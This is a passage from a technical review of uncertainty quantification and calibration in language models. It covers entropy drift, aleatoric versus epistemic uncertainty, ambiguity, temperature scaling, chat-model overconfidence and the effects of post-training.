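All three scores rank the doubtful answer as the more reliable one. Length normalisation cannot correct this, because the answers have the same length. A score has to account for which tokens matter. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six scores, including Shifting Attention to Relevance, which gives more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. Shifting Attention to Relevance would help in this example if it gave the year most of the weight.

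Longer answers are also difficult to score because they are often partly right. A biography may get eighteen of its twenty claims right, so there is no single right-or-wrong outcome to assign a probability to. A user would need a separate confidence for each claim.

Entropy also rises gradually as a base model writes. Cao found this in four model families that continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the same models' loss per token stayed roughly constant or fell slightly from beginning to end.

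Cao fitted a power law in model size to the entropy calibration error, the gap between that entropy and that loss, and found exponents of around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. With those exponents, a model ten times larger would have 89% of the error on text but only 50% on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster on text, with exponents around −0.13. Cao suggests that changes in pretraining data may explain this but could not check, since most developers do not publish the details.

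A simplified model offers a reason for the difference between text and code. Suppose that a language model goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, then with m training examples the probability of generating such a token shrinks as

m^(1/α − 1)

For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, and more data mostly replaces old rare tokens with new ones. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, close to the measured value. The agreement is encouraging but rests on three datasets, and Cao calls for more datasets before treating the link as established.

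This drift makes it risky to apply one entropy threshold to a whole text. A threshold that works for the first sentences of a base model's output would flag too much of the later text, even if the later claims were equally reliable. Instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text, and Cao found that the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Token distributions can also narrow as a reasoning model works towards its answer, so a correction that suits one kind of model may worsen the problem in another.

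### Several right answers

The prompt "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A model that gives each with a probability of 0.5 is always right, although its softmax confidence is only 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69 nats. If the question is instead which faction fought for the king, a model with the same distribution, and so the same confidence and entropy, is right only half the time. The uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric, which means it comes from the question or the world. In the second case it is epistemic, which means it comes from what the model doesn't know.

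A standard formula, which Kang and colleagues review, separates the two by imagining many models that all fit the training data:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + mutual information

The models' average entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the models, is the epistemic part. The uncertainty is all epistemic if two models are each certain of a different answer, and all aleatoric if both give each answer a probability of 0.5. Disagreement can't be measured with a single language model, so *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as an estimate of the aleatoric part, even though semantic entropy is mainly used to detect missing knowledge.

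The formula can count what a user would call ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. It does so, for example, when every model that fits the data spreads its probability over all 365 dates for an unknown birthday. This is why semantic entropy, which *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* classes as aleatoric, can still predict errors on questions with one right answer.

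Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two parts by comparing the model's distribution p over meanings with the true distribution p* of answers:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using p in place of p*, is the epistemic part. If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability, so epistemic uncertainty must be high. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model's average loss is small.

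When a question can have several right answers, entropy no longer indicates epistemic uncertainty. For any prediction p over K answers, the true distribution might also be p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest predicted probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so its entropy, like any other function of it, is the same too.

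To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated true answer distributions from how often the facts occur in English Wikipedia. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", they estimated 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They then measured how often a score ranked the question with higher epistemic uncertainty above another question, which guessing would do half the time (0.5). Semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80 on TriviaQA, whose questions are meant to have one answer, but 0.52 and 0.61 on two sets of questions with several answers. An ensemble of three different models also scored about 0.5 on the first of these two sets.

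These results do not mean that entropy fails to predict wrong answers, because the target is distance from Wikipedia's frequencies. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire question is always right, yet its KL divergence from the estimated distribution is enormous. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested correctness directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured how well 16 scores selected which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ranking. The averages over five instruction-tuned models include these:

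| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every score got worse, but none of these averages fell to zero, so the scores kept some ability to rank answers. The two kinds of difficulty shifted the scores in opposite directions. When a question has N equally good answers, each gets a probability of about 1/N, so a right answer looks doubtful. When a question was vague, the models usually answered one interpretation without asking which the user meant, and their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues counted any definite answer to a vague question as wrong, and the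 vague-question figures depend on this strict rule.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar pattern on existing datasets. On clear questions, the error rate rose with semantic entropy, while on ambiguous ones it was similar at low and high entropy. They also cite a contrary result by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy and agreement among samples remained robust when questions had several answers. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. According to Tomov and colleagues, Yang and colleagues asked models to list all valid answers at once instead of giving one.

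### Attempts to separate ambiguity from ignorance

One distribution over answers is not enough to separate the two. Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a label for whether a question is ambiguous. This improved error prediction by more than 10 points for some scores (100 is a perfect ranking), and labels from a trained classifier, in some form, helped as much as human labels. The label is hard to obtain from output scores alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several readings, each of the six scores identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers trained on hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73.

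*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's ambiguity from its possible clarifications instead of its answers. Given "When did the series The Office end?", a model lists clarifications, such as the American or the British version. The method groups clarifications with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It doesn't generate answers to the clarifications, because gaps in the model's knowledge would then affect the measurement. A model that has learned about only one version may give the same date for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which adds ambiguity that isn't in the question.

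Averaged over three benchmarks, this approach detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. An AUROC of 0.633 is still weak, however. The approach also does not cover clear questions with several right answers, as Nahum and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not help with the English Civil War example.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to detect ambiguity from the hidden state at the end of a medical question, before the model answers. If the probe's score is high, the system asks the user for details. This raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines across four models. In both the training and test data, a language model had rewritten clear exam questions to make them vague. The probe may partly have learned the style of the rewriting, even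 though human checkers confirmed that the rewritten questions were ambiguous.

### Questions about chance

When a prompt asks for a random outcome, a model can give an acceptable answer even if its token probabilities don't match the odds. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die". They collected five answers to each prompt, then five more with wording that specified the odds, such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every answer was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities never matched the true odds.

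GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0 instead of 0.5. Asking for a fair coin lowered it only to 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 gave "4" on the die a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die, instead of 0.17. Asking DeepSeek for a random playing card raised the probability of its answer from 0.6 to 0.994, further from the correct 0.019. In an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues, summarised by Toney-Wails and Wails, the prompt stated the odds, for example by describing a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, but token probabilities still did not match them.

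The experiment is small, and the entropies are approximate because the companies' interfaces show only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Those limits hardly affect the coin result, where nearly all the probability is on one token. Both models are post-trained, so the results provide little evidence about base models. A base model's probabilities would presumably follow how often people write "heads" after such a prompt, which may not be half the time.

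In Wagner and Abend's terms, "heads" is a good response and the model does not need to spread its probability across other answers. A probability of 1.0 can be read here as certainty that the response is acceptable, but this interpretation fails on other prompts. When GPT-4.1 named the country where a dart lands on a map, its answers had an average probability of 0.23, which matched neither the share that were acceptable (100%) nor each country's chance under a uniform draw (0.004).

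Asking the model to report a probability avoids this confusion, and *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks such reports against exact probabilities. The benchmark simulates cases, such as companies that may default on their debts. It hides some of the facts that decide each outcome and computes the exact probability given the rest. For one company, the probability of default given its description is 0.123. Models receive descriptions of other cases with their outcomes, then report a probability for the case being tested. The score is the KL divergence from the exact value.

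Unlike a calibration measure, this score penalises a model that reports the overall default rate for every company. Among the 16 models that Dai and colleagues compared, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on simulated peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks, credit risk and covert messages between AI systems. The benchmark evaluates the probabilities that a model reports, so a good result does not mean that the model's token probabilities can be used as odds.

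## Calibration measured in pretrained and chat language models

Measured calibration depends on the kind of model and the format of the question, so results can look contradictory when these are mixed together. Classifiers built on pretrained networks are nearly calibrated on the task they learned and less so on other data. Base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while chat models are mostly overconfident on them. Many of these studies also tried to correct the calibration with temperature scaling, a method from work on image classifiers that takes little compute.

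### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues trained image and document classifiers and found expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.04 to 0.10 in most of them. In one 110-layer image network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the cross-entropy on the same images rose. The network was getting more accurate at the expense of its probabilities. Their repair leaves the trained network alone and divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature:

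scaled confidence = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) ]

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples the network did not train on. The search takes a fraction of a second. Changing T doesn't change which logit is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

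For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. On a set of news articles, it cut ECE from 0.080 to 0.041. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, overfitted the held-out examples on the 100-class photographs and raised ECE to 0.255. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". The logits were all too large by roughly the same factor.

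That is an error of scale, and temperature only rescales the logits. With two options and a gap d between their logits, the scaled confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). This rises with d at every temperature, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one before scaling still does afterwards, and AUROC doesn't change. With more than two options, the order can shift a little. If one question has option probabilities of 0.60, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 (rounded), and another has 0.55, 0.45 and two near zero, their confidences at T = 2 become 0.41 and 0.53, which reverses the order. But the new order still comes from the same logits, so two questions with identical logits get identical scores at any temperature, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other.

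A temperature also depends on the data used to fit it. For example, if a model's logit gap is always 4 on a set of two-option questions, its raw confidence is 0.98. If 88% of these answers are right in the domain used for fitting, the best temperature is 2. In a harder domain, the same gap might go with an accuracy of 62%. The scaled confidence would still be 0.88, and matching the accuracy would take a temperature of 8. In an easier domain where 98% of such answers are right, the raw confidence was already accurate, and scaling makes it too low. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution, which rules out these cases.

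### Pretrained classifiers outside their domain

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tests whether models stay calibrated on data from a different source than their training data. It covers BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers of about 110 million parameters that are pretrained to fill in hidden words and then fine-tuned to choose among a few labels. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned each model on three tasks and tested it on data from both the training source and a different one. The tasks, with the training source listed first, were judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then MNLI), spotting paraphrases (Quora questions, then tweets), and picking the most plausible continuation of a sentence (SWAG, then HellaSWAG, a version built to exploit the biases of pretrained models).

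On data from the same source, both models had an ECE below 0.03 without any correction. That was a surprise after the image results, since these networks were far larger than the older text classifiers in the comparison and yet mostly as well calibrated or better. Different data raised the error in every case. The figures for BERT, with temperatures fitted on the original source, were:

| Task | Same source: raw, then scaled | Other source: raw, then scaled | Fitted temperature | Best temperature for the other source |
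|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow? | 0.025, 0.011 | 0.070, 0.036 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Paraphrase | 0.027, 0.010 | 0.085, 0.072 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| Continuation | 0.025, 0.009 | 0.126, 0.128 | 0.99 | 3.61 |

On new data, scaling roughly halved the error for sentence inference, where the two best temperatures were close. It removed much less of the error for paraphrases, where they were far apart. On HellaSWAG, where BERT's accuracy dropped from 79% to 34%, it did nothing useful. (The improvement on SWAG itself is odd, because dividing by 0.99 hardly changes a probability. The published figures may average several training runs with temperatures on both sides of 1.)

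Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the right label, gave the opposite pattern. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088. The method lowers confidence everywhere without adjusting for the difficulty of the data, so it improves calibration on the harder dataset but worsens it on the easier one.

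Xiao and colleagues ran a much broader version of this experiment in 2022. They compared 120 pipelines that combined different pretrained models, model sizes, output corrections and training losses. The models came from five families: BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The tasks were sentiment (film reviews, then restaurant reviews), sentence inference (MNLI, then SNLI) and the same continuation task. They repeated training with six random seeds.

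With the standard cross-entropy loss, calibration was worse outside the training domain for all five model families. XLNet's worsened the most, while ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE throughout. BERT was the worst calibrated inside the domain, which Xiao and colleagues tentatively link to its smaller pretraining corpus (16 GB, compared with 85 to 161 GB for the others). Larger versions of the models were calibrated slightly worse inside the domain and better outside it, except on the continuation task, where they were better in both.

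The four output corrections were:

- temperature scaling;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times with random units switched off and averages the predictions;
- an ensemble, which averages five separately fine-tuned copies;
- a variational last layer, which replaces fixed weights in the classifier with distributions and averages 50 draws from them.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by dropout and the ensemble, while the variational layer increased it. The ensemble helped less than it had with older networks, possibly because its five copies started from the same pretrained weights and so made similar mistakes.

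Xiao and colleagues also report that these corrections removed more error outside the domain than inside it. Unfamiliar data has more error to remove, so this need not conflict with the HellaSWAG result. In Desai and Durrett's results, temperature scaling lowered BERT's ECE by about 0.015 on average both inside and outside the domain. That was more than half the error inside the domain and about a sixth of the error outside it.

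The choice of loss also affected calibration. BERT models trained with label smoothing or the Brier score had a lower ECE outside the domain than inside it, so calibration does not always worsen on out-of-domain texts. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, was the best compromise. It was also best at keeping confidence lower on out-of-domain texts. Xiao and colleagues tested this by setting a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the out-of-domain texts as uncertain and counting how many in-domain texts it also flagged. For sentiment and inference, that share was high under every loss, probably because the classifiers were still fairly accurate on the out-of-domain texts and there was less reason for their confidence to fall.

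The study is good evidence that softmax confidence degrades under distribution shift. People sometimes also cite results like these as a reason to take uncertainty from hidden states instead, but the study doesn't test such scores, which might degrade just as much. Every score in it, including those that average over dropout or an ensemble, comes from a predicted distribution over two to four labels. It also doesn't cover generated text, which Xiao and colleagues leave to future work.

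### Base models and the format of the question

Early results for models that generate text were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They improved calibration by training the models further, adjusting the probabilities afterwards, or changing the inputs or outputs.

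In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They labelled the answer options in the prompt with letters and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence. In this format, the largest model was close to calibrated on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with model size in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

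The letters matter because they remove competition between wordings, since the letter B is a single token with no synonyms. Kadavath and colleagues write that they would not expect calibrated answers from a model that could not see the options first. Models that saw the options were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not predict good calibration.

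When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples did not fix the problem. A model can answer ordinary multiple-choice questions by comparing the options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is correct by itself. Good calibration on ordinary multiple choice doesn't show that it can do this. Still, the largest model was well calibrated when the prompt gave a single answer, wrong half the time, and asked whether it was true or false, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

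Judging its own answers was harder for the model. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) for answers the model had sampled itself was near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

The trend with model size may be partly an effect of the lettered answer format. On free-text questions with answers scored by meaning, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the calibration of base models did not depend much on size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model's confidence may roughly match its accuracy when it answers in free text, while the model is still bad at connecting a letter with the text beside it, but neither study tests this explanation.

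Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For the 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia and was very well calibrated. On a story-completion test, AUROC fell to 0.61. The Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because the predictions were uniformly low. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training data raised AUROC to 0.85 and lowered the Brier score to 0.11. So a learned predictor with billions of parameters, like a single fitted temperature, needed training data that covered the new task.

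### Chat models on multiple choice

In a short side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested assistants that Anthropic had trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistants' raw probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different test sets. So the training had mostly inflated the logits by a common factor that was similar across those tasks. They warn that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

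*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the American medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave its chosen option. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. Two models on one exam are weak evidence for this, particularly since OpenAI could have changed much more than size between them.

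A wider comparison does not support it. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models and found their softmax confidence consistently miscalibrated. An earlier version (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) covered 14 models, twelve of them open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families and the other two GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model answered up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, in two phrasings and without solved examples. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to the answer letter it wrote.

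Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its ECE was −0.21, which is not distinguishable from zero. With only 14 models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.36, so the data would also fit a fairly strong tendency for more accurate models to be better calibrated. That range is too wide to support Plaut and colleagues' interpretation that there is no relationship. Still, high accuracy was not enough reason to assume that a model was well calibrated.

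Ranking was different. AUROC rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of the averages over the ten combinations of dataset and phrasing:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

The score beat guessing at a strict significance level in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, and in 20 of 40 for the other four. Weak results are almost unavoidable for the least accurate models, because a model that is guessing has no knowledge for its probabilities to reflect. Among more accurate models, accuracy does not reliably predict how well the score works. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same share of questions correctly, but one had an AUROC of 0.60 and the other 0.76.

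Plaut and colleagues also ranked answers by the largest logit before the softmax. This worked less well than softmax confidence in 10 of the 12 open models, though the difference was tiny in Falcon 7B. For Llama 3 70B, AUROC was 0.82 with softmax confidence and 0.73 with the largest logit. The gap between the chosen option's logit and the others is usually a better predictor of correctness than the size of its logit alone.

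To test whether the ranking was good enough to use, Plaut and colleagues gave the models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and minus c points for a wrong answer. If the probabilities were calibrated, the best threshold for answering could be calculated without further data. Answering gains p − (1 − p)c points on average, where p is the probability of being right, so the model should answer whenever p is above c / (1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.67 for c = 2. An overconfident model exceeds these thresholds far too often, so Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold using 20 labelled questions. Scores improved substantially at both penalties, even though 20 labels are far too few to draw a reliability diagram.

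Plaut and colleagues conclude from these results and those of Kadavath and colleagues that fine-tuning for chat degrades calibration. This is plausible, but Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, and the before-and-after evidence from Kadavath and colleagues comes from a quick experiment on one series of models. Nakkiran and colleagues compared successive training stages within another model family and found that the models became poorly calibrated after preference training but not after training on example responses alone.

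### Scores for free text

Most uses of a chat model, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no single right answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) sets up a common test for written output. It covers eleven tasks in question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking, the last in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. It implements 29 uncertainty scores, including sequence probability, token entropy, agreement among samples, stated confidence and a few methods that compare a text's hidden states with those of the training data. Vashurin and colleagues note that the simple scores based on token probabilities often perform about as well as those that need much more computation.

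Fact-checking requires a score for each claim, which rules out some methods. Sequence probability is easy to adapt by multiplying the probabilities of only the claim's tokens. Agreement among samples is harder to use because a second biography of the same person may never mention the claim. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the scores in the benchmark, was designed for scoring individual claims. It replaces tokens in the claim with the model's own alternatives and checks which replacements change the meaning, so uncertainty between "wrote" and "authored" doesn't count as uncertainty about the fact.

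Many of these scores aren't probabilities. Entropy can exceed 1, so ECE cannot be applied to it directly, and a user can't tell whether an entropy of 3 is bad. Vashurin and colleagues convert raw scores into confidence between 0 and 1, using held-out texts of known quality. Simple rescaling puts the scores in this range but doesn't make them interpretable. A better method sorts the held-out texts into bins by raw score and reports the average quality in each bin. If texts with entropies between 2 and 3 had an average quality of 0.6, a new text in that range gets 0.6. Texts in the same bin get the same confidence, so their ranking relative to each other is lost. Like temperature scaling, the conversion uses nothing about the new text except its raw score.

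Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that the ranking of such scores can depend on how answers are graded. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer more than 11,000 trivia questions and graded each answer by its word overlap with a reference. Computing AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong, which means choosing how much overlap counts as right. Sequence probability looked worse than the other scores with a cut-off below 0.2, but was the best of them with a cut-off above 0.8. There is no principled way to choose the cut-off, so papers using the same model, questions and scores can disagree about which score is best.

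Their alternative, rank-calibration, drops the cut-off. It asks only that answers with higher uncertainty be worse on average. In symbols, if reg(u) is the average quality of answers with uncertainty u, then for every u

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

An answer among the 10% least uncertain should then belong to a group whose expected quality is in the top 10%. The rank-calibration error measures departures from this equality, and it works for scores on any scale. However, a score that is the same for every answer satisfies the equality perfectly, a weakness that ECE shares.

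In their review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on three question-answering datasets. They also found that recent models were overconfident in some free-text answers and underconfident in others. Miscalibration was greater on Natural Questions, which they attributed to difficulty, ambiguity and distribution shift. Smaller models needed correction more than larger ones.

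### Newer models in 2026

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured four more recent models on classification tasks that include tool choice, toxicity, medical exams and customer requests. Each prompt contained labelled examples of the task. The three open models faced eight datasets and Gemini-2.5-Flash faced four of them. These are the average errors with randomly chosen examples, by a smoothed version of ECE:

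| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The temperature column shows results from the better of two fitting methods. The uncorrected errors of 0.10 to 0.26 are at least as large as those that concerned Guo and colleagues in 2017. These are averages, and the error varied widely between tasks. Phi-4-mini had an error of 0.47 on WildGuard, which tests whether a model can detect harmful prompts, and 0.15 on a set of product reviews. Adding more examples to the prompt generally raised accuracy but reduced the uncorrected calibration error only slightly, a weaker benefit than Kadavath and colleagues found in base models. Examples that resembled the test question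 helped more and lowered Phi-4-mini's average error to 0.18.

CalibFormer, Dhar and colleagues' method, treats the examples in the prompt as a small held-out set. As the model reads the examples one by one, it predicts each label before reaching it. A separate network with 0.6 million parameters receives those predictions and whether they were right, then estimates the chance that the model's answer to the test question is correct. Dhar and colleagues trained this network on three other models and ten other tasks, and it needed no further training for the models and tasks in the table. Unlike a temperature fitted once on another dataset, CalibFormer uses evidence from the current task about how far to trust the model on that kind of question. It cannot distinguish between two test questions that follow the same examples and produce the same output probabilities.

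Fitting a temperature to a few examples is less dependable. On the product reviews, fitting raised Qwen's error from 0.049 to 0.070 because the model was already well calibrated there. On medical exam questions, one way of fitting raised Gemini's error from 0.113 to 0.123, and the other lowered it to 0.062.

Three of the four models are small, the fourth dates from 2025, and all the tasks have fixed labels. The results therefore extend the finding of miscalibration to newer models but do not show whether the largest current systems are also miscalibrated. Developers seldom publish calibration figures for those systems.

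### Access to token probabilities

Outsiders often can't measure the calibration of the largest systems because the companies that run them limit the data they release. Anyone with the weights of an open model can read every logit, but commercial interfaces return less, and how much varies by model. When Plaut and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities but no logits. Toney-Wails and Wails could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step for GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. Dhar and colleagues obtained log probabilities from Gemini-2.5-Flash but tested no other commercial model, citing the limited log probabilities of such interfaces as one reason.

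How much these limits matter depends on the score. Temperature scaling can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because log pₖ is zₖ minus a constant shared by all tokens, which does not change the softmax. For multiple choice, a list of 20 tokens is usually enough, since it will normally include the answer letters. The limits affect entropy more. Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.95 and the least likely of them has 0.001. The missing 0.05 could add between about 0.35 and 0.73 nats, depending on how it is spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

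If an interface returns only text, a user can still ask the model to state its confidence, or estimate the probability of an answer by sampling repeatedly. Precise estimates require many samples. With 20 samples, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.9 has a standard error of 0.07, which is as large as many of the calibration errors the user would be trying to detect.

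## Controlled comparisons of post-training and reasoning

To find out what damages calibration, researchers start from one model or model family and change only its training or how it answers. Most of these experiments test whether training on rewards raises a model's confidence even when its answers are unreliable.

### Log loss and reward on the same question

Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, and answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on 40%. The model gives A a probability of p and B the rest. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest at p = 0.6. Reinforcement learning instead samples answers and raises the probability of those that earn more reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, just as always calling heads was the best way to predict the biased coin.

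Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a weight β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The best distribution then multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(expected reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B, and A's expected reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, a probability of about 0.92. With β = 1, the probability would rise only to 0.65, but the model would also have less room to learn.

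With the same penalty, an answer that starts at a calibrated 0.7 ends at 0.99. It still ranks above one that started at 0.6, so the model keeps its discrimination despite losing its calibration. The log-odds also grow by a similar factor in both cases, about six, so dividing the logits by one temperature would restore most of the calibration. This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a single temperature largely corrected their assistants' calibration. But real training never quite reaches the optimum, and an update on one question also changes the answers to others, so experiments are needed to measure how much calibration a model loses in practice.

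### Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a broad comparison with more than 650 tests. They took base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Google models, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and used questions from four datasets:

- GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems;
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level maths;
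- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions;
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The confidence score was semantic confidence, estimated from 50 sampled answers.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Reasoning before answering made them miscalibrated on the maths problems. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in all three answer styles, and usually overconfident.

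Among the base models that answered directly, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. However, an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its share of wrong answers. A model that is always certain and 90% accurate has an error of 0.1. If training raises its accuracy to 95% and it remains always certain, the error falls to 0.05. Beyond this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models.

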